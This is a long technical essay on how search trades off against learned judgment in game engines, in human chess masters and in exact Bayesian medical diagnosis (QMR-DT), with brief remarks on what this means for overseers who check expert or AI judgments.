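Stockfish searches with alpha-beta pruning. AlphaGo Zero and Leela Chess Zero use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a small part of the game tree one position at a time. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero does this. Its network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The *policy* gives every legal move a probability, and the *value* estimates who will win. For each move in the tree, the program stores the policy's probability P, the number of visits N, and Q, the average value of the positions it has found beyond that move. It then repeats three steps, which together make one *simulation*:

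1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree downwards. At each turn it takes the move with the highest Q + U, until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds it to the tree.
3. The program carries the new value back up the path, adds one visit to each move along the way and updates the averages.

When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. The term U is a bonus for promising moves that have had few visits:

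U = c × P × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + N)

The constant c sets how widely the program explores. Braun (2026) uses 1.5 in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its bonus is 0.11, for a total of 0.21. Move B has a probability of 0.1, four visits and an average value of 0, but its bonus of 0.30 gives it a higher total. The next simulation therefore tries B, although A has done better so far. If three more visits don't raise B's average, its bonus drops far enough for the program to return to A.

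Search can override the network's first choice. In Braun's example, a move that wins a pawn starts with a high probability. Once the search finds a dangerous reply, the move's average falls and most later visits go to a safer alternative.

The search also leaves out nearly all of the tree. There are 129,960 ways to play the first two stones on an empty Go board, and the 1,600 simulations that AlphaGo Zero used per move in training can reach at most one in 80 of them. The program uses its learned policy to choose which lines to examine and its learned value function to score them, so this kind of search only partly replaces learned judgment.

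### AlphaGo Zero with and without lookahead

In 2017, Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament both with and without search. It reached 3,055 Elo when it played the policy's most probable move, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The gap of 2,130 points implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search. No match could confirm those odds directly, and such ratings rest on results against players of intermediate strength.

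Better training had also replaced a lot of search. AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that beat the European champion in 2015, searched on 176 graphics processors and rated 3,144 in the same tournament. The new network nearly matched that rating without searching.

### Chess ratings with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues made the same comparison for several chess programs, with 400 games between each pair. "Policy only" means playing the policy's top move. "Value only" means scoring the position after each legal move and playing the move with the best score.

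| Engine | Policy only | Value only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | | | 2,711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | | | 2,935 |

Four hundred simulations raised the rating of AlphaZero's value network by 478 points and Leela's by 440. Leela's value network without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, so using the better network helped nearly as much as adding 400 simulations.

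The 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues has an Elo rating of 2,299, which is 412 points below Stockfish with 0.05 seconds per legal move, the setting that produced the network's training scores. The network's expected score per game against Stockfish at that setting is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(412/400)), or about 0.085, so it should score 8 or 9 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point.

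How a program uses its search time also matters. Both Stockfish settings take about 1.5 seconds for a typical position with 30 legal moves, but their ratings differ by 224 points. One setting gives every move the same time, while the other lets Stockfish drop bad moves early and look further into good ones. This difference in how time is divided probably explains most of the rating gap.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three untested reasons why the network rated almost 600 points higher against humans on Lichess than against other programs. First, programs play on in lost positions where people tend to resign, and the network sometimes fails to finish a won game. When several moves all score close to 100%, it may switch between winning plans without making progress. To limit this, the team let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever both the network and Stockfish gave all five more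 than a 99% chance of winning. Second, people and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Third, a chess master who reviewed some of the games noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board tournament ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in games with long thinking times.

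### What each tenfold increase in search adds

Braun measured one chess network over a much wider range of search. The network has 6.32 million parameters and learned only by playing itself, over two and a half days on eight graphics cards rented for $43.20. Braun then tested it against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits, in matches of 100 games.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain |
|---|---|---|
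| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search turned a mediocre player into a very strong one while taking less than five seconds per move. A program that tried every move would use up 100,000 positions before looking four turns ahead, so even the longest search relied heavily on the policy to choose which lines to follow.

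The gains shrink as the search grows. In a separate test between 200 and 1,600 simulations, each doubling added about 81 points, so 100 more points took about 2.4 times as much search. At the rate of the last tenfold increase in search, 100 more points would take 5.4 times as much.

The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points. The longest searches also ran 16 simulations at once to save time, so each simulation chose its path without the results of the other 15. In a test at 1,000 simulations, running them in parallel seemed to lower the rating by about 45 points, which is within the margin of error.

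### How much extra search a weaker network needs

Braun also trained a smaller network, with about 470,000 parameters, on positions and search results from the full network's training. Its rating was 2,697 with 10,000 simulations and 2,873 with 100,000. With 1,000 simulations, the full network's rating was 2,823 or 2,925, depending on the opponent. The smaller network therefore needed roughly 100 times as many simulations to reach about the same level. Each of its simulations took about a thirteenth of the arithmetic, so it still needed seven or eight times as much arithmetic in total.

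With shorter searches, a smaller multiple of simulations was enough to make up the difference. An earlier network of similar size matched its own, larger teacher when it ran 850 simulations to the teacher's 64, about 13 times as many. Given equal time, however, it ran only 186 simulations and trailed the teacher by 166 points, because smaller networks use the hardware less efficiently and building the search tree also takes time.

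Giving both sides more search did not reliably help the weaker evaluator catch up. In one experiment, a small network trailed by 176 points when each side ran 25 simulations and by 258 when each ran 250. The final small network trailed by 417 points at 10,000 simulations each and 378 at 100,000, a difference within the margin of error. If that network kept gaining 176 points for every tenfold increase in its simulations, it would need about 14 million to match the full network's best rating.

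These multiples matter for oversight because an overseer might trust a simpler evaluator but not the strongest one. In Braun's experiments, the simpler evaluator could match the stronger one's play at moderate search levels with about 13 to 100 times as many simulations. This is a substantial increase in computation, but far less than searching 10¹²³ lines would require.

### Training compute and playing compute

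Developers can make a game-playing program stronger by using more compute in training or more search during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search extra training can replace in Hex by training about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. On the largest board, a program trained with ten times as much compute played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position evaluated per move.

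Jones had expected search during play to need far less computation than training, since a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. But the program is trained only once and has to search at every move. A tenfold increase in training is therefore worthwhile if the program will play enough games, while someone with a single hard position would do better to search.

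Over most of the range that Jones studied, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo, and a program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of its games. The win rate would be the same if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the player with the highest number won. Jones suggests that the programs might be sampling from a pool of strategies in this way, but treats the similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

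The training compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each step in board size, or about 118,000-fold from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Over the same range, the number of orders in which players could fill the board rises from 362,880 to about 6 × 10¹²⁰. Learning avoided almost all of this growth, but the compute it needed still rose exponentially with the board's side length. "Perfect" here means that the programs played evenly against MoHex, a program that plays these boards perfectly, though they may still make mistakes in some positions.

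Language models can similarly use more computation per answer in place of more pre-training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that ten times more computation per answer improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training, with gains often levelling off after a few tenfold increases. The extra computation helps most when the answer is objectively checkable, as in mathematics and programming, or when the task would take a person a long time. A developer can also use a thousand times more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one, whereas a larger model needs more computation for every answer.

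### Stronger networks without search in 2026

Networks that play without search have improved since 2024. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose design follows the geometry of the board. Using a single pass per move, the network reached 2,374 Elo, 75 points above the network of Ruoss and colleagues, with about 1/56 of the computation. Using one pass per legal move, it reached 2,466. The network also improved play with search. When Monroe and colleagues put it into the full Leela engine, it added more than 100 Elo points at each of three time limits, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament.

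Playing without search can still take a lot of computation. Monroe and colleagues count 427 billion operations for the 270-million-parameter network to choose a move. With that much computation, Braun's small network could run about 1,000 simulations, enough for a rating of at least 2,800 on Braun's scale. The two networks are rated on different scales, so this does not prove that the small network with search is stronger, but it does undermine the assumption that learned evaluation always takes less computation than explicit search.

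Miłosz and colleagues tried to strengthen the 2,374-rated network further by having it play itself without search. The best version gained only about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. Their tests also show where the original network fails. A mate in five requires five correct moves from the attacker, and the network's success rate falls as the mate gets longer:

| Moves to checkmate | Positions solved |
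|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

A modest search could repair many of these failures. If a program already has the attacker's moves for a mate in five, it only needs to check the defender's four replies. With 35 choices for each reply, that makes about 1.5 million lines, which an engine can examine quickly. The network also often comes close to finding the right move, which was its second choice in 71% of the tactical puzzles it failed.

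Networks that play without search are also weak in unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network on ordinary chess and entered it in tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish. The network rated 115 points above Stockfish at skill level 2 (out of 20) in ordinary chess, but 124 points below it in Chess960, which shuffles the back-row starting pieces. In Horde, where one side has 36 pawns and no king, it finished last behind five versions of an engine that searches. It still made legal moves about 96% of the time in Horde, so it had learned the rules of movement better than it had learned to adapt its strategy. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish's play suffered less in Chess960 because it searches for the best move in the same way from any starting position.

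### A blind spot that more search did not remove

Search is much less effective when an opponent steers the game into positions that the network misjudges. KataGo, a leading Go program, combines a network with tree search and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat it. The program gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, called a *cyclic group*, then captures it. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved.

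*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that adversaries of this kind won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although amateur players easily beat these adversaries. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack and convincingly beat several superhuman programs with it, without computer help.

The adversary could still beat KataGo when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, about 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training. KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to KataGo's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that adversaries win less often as KataGo searches more, but a newly trained adversary still won 56% of games against the updated program at 65,536 simulations per move.

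A likely explanation is that tree search averages many network evaluations, which reduces only errors that vary from position to position. If the network wrongly treats the ring as safe in every position that contains it, thousands of simulations repeat the mistake. The search can discover the danger only by reaching positions where the capture has already happened or is close enough for the network to recognise. Those positions may be many turns away, and the policy may give a low probability to the moves that lead there. Without useful guidance from the network, the number of lines to examine multiplies with every turn, as expected from the original argument.

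KataGo's average results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness. An overseer who checks an AI's judgment with a search that relies on that judgment could miss an error in the same way, especially if someone chose the case to exploit it.

### What "exponential" means for engines

In ordinary play, the amount of search required grows exponentially with the rating. If each doubling of search adds 81 points, each further 81 points requires twice as much search. At the slower rate of Braun's last tenfold increase, 500 more points would take about 4,500 times as much search.

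The exponential growth in search needed for higher ratings depends partly on the rating scale. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so at 81 points per doubling, twice the search multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The search required therefore grows polynomially with the odds. The exponential growth in the original argument comes instead from the number of turns in the game, but an engine can improve without searching to the end of the game.

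Chess engines can reach a high standard without a learned evaluation. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used an evaluation that people had designed, as did leading engines for years afterwards. The paper puts the first version of Stockfish at 2,747 Elo and Stockfish 18, which has a learned evaluation, at 3,692. Some of this difference comes from better search. However, the newer engine's scores are harder to explain. For example, it may correctly value the exchange of a bad knight for a good bishop without giving any reason that a person could check.

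## How far ahead human chess masters look

Human chess players, like engines, combine recognising at a glance what matters in a position with calculating by imagining moves and replies. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1940s about which ability separates masters from weaker players. If it is mostly recognition, an overseer who wanted to replace a master's judgment with explicit steps would have to search far more than the master does.

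### Thinking aloud and recalling positions

In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, De Groot (1978) describes experiments he ran between 1938 and 1943. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. The players ranged from amateurs to two world champions.

De Groot found that masters chose better moves than weaker players but, contrary to his expectation, did not calculate deeper. In the position he gave to the most players, the 19 participants examined only about five different first moves on average. He concluded that masters see more in a position than weaker players do, especially the important things. Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, recalls de Groot's most striking example, in which world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur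 did after 15 minutes.

The evidence on depth is thin, because de Groot's statistical comparison covered only five grandmasters and five experts (strong players below master level) in a single position. In his records, stronger players also tended to return to a promising move and examine it further. One weak player went through nine moves in 28 minutes without returning to any of them.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested what players see at a glance. A master, a strong club player and a beginner each looked at a position for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it from memory. The middlegame positions had 24 to 26 pieces and the endgames had 12 to 15. The last column gives results for a second set of positions, taken from a book of chess puzzles.

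| Player | Middlegame pieces correct | Endgame pieces correct | Puzzle positions, share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | about 8 | 81% |
| Club player | about 8 | about 7 | 49% |
| Beginner | about 4 | about 4 | 33% |

When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost this advantage, so his memory was not better in general. All three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Chase and Simon proposed that masters store familiar groups of pieces, which they called *chunks*, as single items. Someone with room for five items in short-term memory can then recall 20 or more pieces. Knowing the particular game hardly mattered, since the master scored 83% on puzzle positions he recognised and 79% on the others.

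Chase and Simon had only one player at each level. Later experiments found that strong players also recall random positions reliably better than weaker players do, so their advantage does not depend entirely on realistic arrangements. Recalling a position is also a different task from choosing a move. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst objected that a chunk of a few pieces is too small to suggest a particular move. Gobet replies that common chunks grow into larger *templates* that can. In his computer model of a grandmaster, templates suggest 62% of the moves that the search considers, and chunks suggest another 23%. Those percentages come from a simulation, not from measurements of grandmasters.

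### Playing with less time

Recognition takes seconds and calculation can take minutes, so several researchers have compared fast and slow games. Gobet and Herbert Simon studied matches in which Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once, which left him roughly a quarter to an eighth of the usual time for each move. They first estimated that this lowered his playing strength by about 100 Elo points, which would have moved him from first in the world to about tenth. With four more matches included, his median performance was 2,682, but the middle half of his results spanned more than 200 points.

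Gobet and Simon considered Kasparov's rating loss small and took it as evidence for recognition. Braun measured a gain of 81 points per doubling of an engine's search. At that rate, the same cut in time would have cost the engine 160 to 240 points. Kasparov therefore seems to have depended somewhat less on search than the engine did, although the two rating scales are not strictly comparable.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, analyzed three samples of blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results still accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. This does not show that recognition alone accounts for 81% of skill, because a player who calculates well in slow games may also calculate well in fast ones.

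Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, analysed games from an online server and from world championship matches and reached a different conclusion. In both, the skill difference between two players predicted the result less well when time limits were tighter. They inferred that slow processes such as search matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Their finding is compatible with Burns's, because players can rank in nearly the same order in blitz as in slow chess even if the gaps between them are smaller.

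Chabris and Hearst compared how the same top grandmasters played at different speeds and in blindfold games, where they could not see the position. A computer counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move.

| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
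| Blindfold | about the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst saw the difference between classical and rapid games as evidence that search matters. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion, because players in rapid games had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36% more blunders. Neither side had a theory that predicted how large the increase should be. The blunder count also misses small errors, and Gobet notes that top players probably lose more games by accumulating small errors than by blundering.

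### Evidence that stronger players search more

The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that de Groot's experiment was too weak to detect differences in search. He thought chess skill depends on search, general knowledge and evaluation, with little role for pattern recognition. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek et al., 2026) describes experiments in which players chose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards. Both conditions should interfere with search more than with recognition, and both hurt experts more than novices.

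Extra thinking time also helps strong players. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Moxley and colleagues compared the first move players mentioned with the move they finally chose. Experts and weaker players both improved on their first idea, in both easy and hard positions.

Stronger players do not always search more. *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, an article on Chess.com, reports Pertti Saariluoma's 1990 study of tactical positions. Masters rated about 2200 looked at 52 positions and up to 5.1 moves ahead, while international masters and grandmasters looked at 23 positions and 3.6 moves ahead. When researchers repeated de Groot's procedure in 2011 with 22 players, the international masters and grandmasters searched faster than the experts.

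Kuperwajs and colleagues mention a proposal that would fit this pattern, in which better search may account for most of the progress from novice to expert, and better recognition for the step from expert to grandmaster. They regard the dispute as unresolved and point out that nobody yet has a theory that describes human chess planning step by step.

### Planning depth in a simpler game

Chess is so complicated that researchers struggle to predict individual players' moves, which makes it hard to work out how far ahead the players looked. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. It has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search completely.

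The model of a human player scores a position by counting features such as three pieces in a row, then searches the most promising moves first. It drops moves with low scores and sometimes leaves out a feature, just as people overlook things. Researchers adjusted the model until it matched a person's choices, so they could estimate how far ahead the person planned, how often the person overlooked features and how accurately the person valued them.

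Thirty people played five sessions each and gained about 90 Elo points on average. The team attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, while the players' valuation of features became slightly worse. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one move. Among 1,000 users of a phone app who had played at least 100 games, depth also increased and oversights fell. These users improved their valuation as well, because they had started with poorer valuations and had more to learn.

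The depths are estimates from a model, and the typical figure of four to six moves is higher than the players reported. In an experiment with time limits, players who had 20 seconds per move planned deeper than those who had five, but they did not play better, apparently because they overlooked more features.

Van Opheusden and colleagues also found that better players remembered the relevant features of a position more accurately. They suggest that sharper perception lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper. They expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess, which has many features that beginners do not notice. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept that players of this game search deeper as they improve, but call the game "relatively simple". A hundred games are also a small fraction of a chess master's experience.

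### When thinking longer helps

In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (2025), Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues examined two chess positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In one, Stockfish preferred the same move whether it searched one turn ahead or 15. In the other, the deeper search found a better move, which raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

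Players with more time found better moves only in the second position. The weaker players improved greatly, while the stronger ones already chose good moves in the fastest games. Two positions cannot represent chess as a whole, but an analysis of 12.5 million games found a related pattern. People thought longer in positions where search was more useful, and strong players did this more than weak ones. Strong players therefore seem to judge quickly when they need to calculate.

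Uwe Sunde, Dainis Zegners and Anthony Strittmatter studied about 3,600 games between professionals rated at least 2500. The news site Silicon Canals reported in 2026 that a long think by such a player may also be a warning that the player is already uncertain. An overseer could use long thinks to choose which expert judgments to check, but would miss mistakes that experts make quickly and confidently.

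### Fifty positions against millions

Suppose a master spends three minutes on a move and examines 52 positions, the number in Saariluoma's study, while looking five turns ahead. With 35 legal moves per turn, there are about 52 million lines of that length, so the master examines roughly one position for every million lines. An alpha-beta search that always tried the best move first would still have to check about 44,000 lines, or 850 times the master's count. To look ten turns ahead, it would have to check about 105 million lines.

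Braun's engine can run 100,000 simulations in under five seconds, so it could examine at least 3.6 million positions in three minutes, or about 70,000 for each position the master examines. The master's count is rough, since people may consider some positions too briefly to mention them, but even if the true count were ten times higher, the ratio would still be about 7,000 to one.

The master can examine so few positions by judging both which moves to ignore and how good the position at the end of each line is. AlphaGo Zero's network makes the same two kinds of judgment. An ideal alpha-beta search would replace only the first and would still need a way to score the final positions.

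Gobet wrote in 2003 that computers must search orders of magnitude more than people to play equally well. Trained networks have since reduced the search needed, and Braun's network plays well with only 100 simulations per move. Both people and computers still need a good learned evaluation to play well with so little search.

### What masters can explain

Masters can report many of their calculations. De Groot's subjects named the moves they were considering, the replies they expected and their opinion of the result, all of which another player can check on a board. They have more difficulty explaining why those moves came to mind. Chase and Simon thought that a player's perception of the board was too fast to describe accurately and "probably unavailable to conscious introspection". This supports the original argument's premise that experts cannot report their heuristics, but only for judgments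 made before calculation.

De Groot also found that the arguments players gave aloud for a move were nearly always incomplete. Players examined a few lines, then relied on intuition to become certain enough to decide. He described chess thinking as mainly non-verbal, and noted that someone can use a method of play without ever putting it into words.

Players' explanations after choosing a move may also be unreliable. According to a widely used psychological account of verbal reports, people can accurately describe what they are attending to, but if asked later about information they never attended to, they have to infer an answer instead of remembering it. A master who explains why a move "looked right" may therefore give a sensible reason that played no part in the choice.

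Even reports made during the search can be wrong. In one set of experiments, chess experts who had noticed a familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar one. They missed a better move that similar players found easily when the experimenters changed the position to remove the familiar solution.

An inaccurate account of a master's thinking can still be useful to an overseer. If a master says that an attack wins because the king has no escape square, other players can check that claim whether or not it was the reason for the move. If the master reports only an impression, they have no such claim to check. De Groot observed that experience tends to turn into explicit knowledge when players teach or write about chess, so some impressions can become checkable rules, but his experiments did not measure how many.

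## Medical diagnosis by exact probability calculation

An experienced doctor can often name a likely cause soon after hearing the symptoms. An explicit calculation could replace this judgment by going through every combination of diseases, computing how well each one fits the symptoms and adding up the results. Because a patient can have several diseases at once, the number of combinations doubles with each disease added, much as the number of cases in chess multiplies with each turn. With 600 diseases there are 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

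Researchers have studied this calculation on QMR-DT, a probabilistic version of Quick Medical Reference, a large expert system for internal medicine. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013) reports that QMR-DT has 600 diseases, 4,000 findings (such as symptoms and test results) and 40,000 links between them.

### Bayesian networks and the noisy-OR rule

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete description of the patient. *Inference* means calculating the probability of some variables, such as diseases, from the observed values of others. In QMR-DT, every arrow runs from a disease to a finding. The network treats diseases as independent of each other before any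 findings are known, and findings as independent of each other once all the diseases are known.

A finding with 150 possible causes would need a table with 2¹⁵⁰ rows. The *noisy-OR rule* replaces the table with 150 numbers, one for each disease's chance of causing the finding by itself. The finding is absent only if every disease the patient has fails to cause it. If one disease fails 10% of the time and another 50%, a patient with both lacks the finding 5% of the time. QMR-DT also includes a "leak", a small chance that something outside the network causes the finding. The following example omits the leak.

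Suppose a patient has a fever, which three diseases can cause. Disease A affects 10% of patients and causes fever in 90% of them, B affects 20% and causes it in 50%, and C affects 10% and causes it in 20%.

| Diseases present | Probability before the finding | Chance of fever | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.648 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.072 | 0.90 | 0.06480 |
| B | 0.162 | 0.50 | 0.08100 |
| C | 0.072 | 0.20 | 0.01440 |
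| A and B | 0.018 | 0.95 | 0.01710 |
| A and C | 0.008 | 0.92 | 0.00736 |
| B and C | 0.018 | 0.60 | 0.01080 |
| A, B and C | 0.002 | 0.96 | 0.00192 |

The products add up to 0.19738, the overall chance of fever. The four rows that include A add up to 0.09118, so the probability of A is 0.09118 ÷ 0.19738, or about 46%. The same method gives 56% for B and 17% for C. Each additional disease doubles the number of rows, and dividing the rows among a tree of human workers would not reduce the total number of rows.

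### Quickscore needs far fewer terms

*A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 2013) describes a shortcut called Quickscore, first published in 1989. Quickscore first calculates the probability that a finding is absent. Because the diseases are independent, this is a product with one factor per disease. Disease A causes no fever if the patient doesn't have A (0.9) or has A without the fever (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 0.91. The factors for B and C are 0.90 and 0.98. The product of all three is 0.80262, and subtracting it from 1 gives a fever probability of 0.19738, the same total as in the table. With 600 diseases, Quickscore multiplies 600 factors instead of adding 2⁶⁰⁰ terms.

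Any number of absent findings fit into a single product of this kind, but present findings do not. Suppose the patient also has a rash, which B causes half the time and the other diseases never cause. The chance of both findings is 1, minus the chance of no fever, minus the chance of no rash, plus the chance of neither:

1 − 0.80262 − 0.90 + 0.75803 = 0.05541

Quickscore calculates one product for every subset of the findings present in a patient, so it calculates four products for two findings and 2ᵐ for m findings. Its running time therefore grows exponentially with the number of findings present, but only linearly with the number of diseases.

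Quickscore typically took less than a minute on a Macintosh II for cases with nine present findings. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011) used 48 much harder cases from published clinical conferences, with a median of 36 present findings and a maximum of 61. Exact calculation took an average of 27 seconds on a 1990s workstation for the four cases with 20 or fewer present findings, but Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that it would take an average of 50 years per case for the full set.

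Faster computers have raised this limit. With 36 present findings and 600 diseases, Quickscore needs about 4 × 10¹³ multiplications, which would take 40 seconds at a trillion per second. With 61 findings, it would take about 44 years at that speed, or 16 days on a thousand such machines. The true times would be longer. The products are alternately added and subtracted and nearly cancel, so the program has to carry many extra digits. Jaakkola and Jordan ran into rounding problems with only 16 findings. Still, exact calculation is probably feasible today for many cases that were impractical in the 1990s.

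### Treewidth

Quickscore depends on the noisy-OR rule. More general methods exploit missing links between variables. For example, in a chain of 600 yes-or-no variables, each might affect only the next. A program can then find the probability of the last variable by combining the first two, keeping one number for each value of the second, combining those numbers with the third, and so on. It handles four combinations at each of 599 steps, or 2,396 in total.

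*Treewidth* measures how far a network departs from this easy case. To calculate it, first link every pair of variables that share a direct effect, and ignore the direction of the arrows. Then arrange groups of variables in a tree so that:

- every linked pair appears together in at least one group
- all the groups that contain a given variable are connected to each other in the tree

The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. A chain has treewidth 1. In the fever example, A, B, C and fever are all linked to each other and must share a group, so the treewidth is 3.

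Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter showed in 1988 that treewidth is important for inference, according to *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022). If each variable has a limited number of values, the running time of their method grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the size of the network. Inference can therefore be easy even in a very large network if its treewidth is small.

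QMR-DT has a large treewidth. Jaakkola and Jordan found that the largest set of variables all linked to each other had a median size of 151.5 in the conference cases. These variables must share a group, so a general method would have to handle more than 10⁴⁵ combinations of their values. Quickscore needs only about 7 × 10¹⁰ products for the median case because it uses the noisy-OR rule, which the diagram of links does not show. A large treewidth therefore makes exact calculation impractical for methods that rely only on the diagram, but not necessarily for methods that also use what is in the tables.

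In 2010, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth. A new algorithm refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, which removed the theorem's premise. According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm can also count the solutions to a formula, a task close to inference. But it only works on formulas whose conditions have a fixed maximum length, and it has no advantage at any practical size.

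### What the hardness theorems cover

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, or at least as difficult as every problem in NP. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a Bayesian network can represent any logical formula, so a general inference method could determine whether the formula has a solution. Cooper's theorem applies to methods that must work for every network.

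Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showed that the difficulty remains even for simple formulas. In a formula such as "(a or b) and (a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c)", nothing is negated, so setting every variable to true satisfies it. Counting all the solutions to such formulas is still #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

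*Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout and de Campos, 2015) turns such a formula into a network of the same shape as QMR-DT. Each variable becomes a disease with a 50% probability, and each bracket becomes a finding that is present exactly when at least one of its two diseases is. The probability that all the findings are present equals the share of settings that satisfy the formula. In this example it is 7/16, because six settings with *a* true and one with *a* false satisfy the formula. Restricting networks to two layers and plain OR rules therefore does not make exact inference easy in general.

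Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probability is also NP-hard, whether the answer must be within a fixed margin of less than one half or within a fixed factor of the true value. When the true probability is zero, an answer within a fixed factor must also be zero, so the method has to decide whether any solution exists. Using random numbers doesn't help unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most theorists doubt.

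The observed findings make approximation difficult. A program can estimate the overall probability of a disease or finding by simulating many patients at random. To estimate the probability given a real patient's findings, it has to give weight to simulated patients who match those findings, and there may be almost none.

In 1997 Dagum and Luby described a class of networks for which a randomised method gives good approximations in polynomial time. Huggins summarises the condition as a limit on the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that a variable's causes can give it. Networks with near-certain rules, the kind that can represent logical formulas, break this condition. Noisy-OR networks can break it too. If a finding has 150 possible causes that each fail to produce it half the time, the chance that it is absent ranges from nearly 1 to 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

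Like chess on the ordinary board, QMR-DT has a fixed size, so these theorems do not determine how long any particular diagnosis takes.

### What VP ≠ VNP adds

Quickscore uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 limit what any method restricted to these operations can do. An *algebraic circuit* is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that can reuse intermediate results. Computational Complexity defines **VP** as the families of polynomials that have polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, and that algebraic circuits of polynomial size can compute. **VNP** contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. Exact inference has the same form because it adds up a product of table entries for every combination of diseases.

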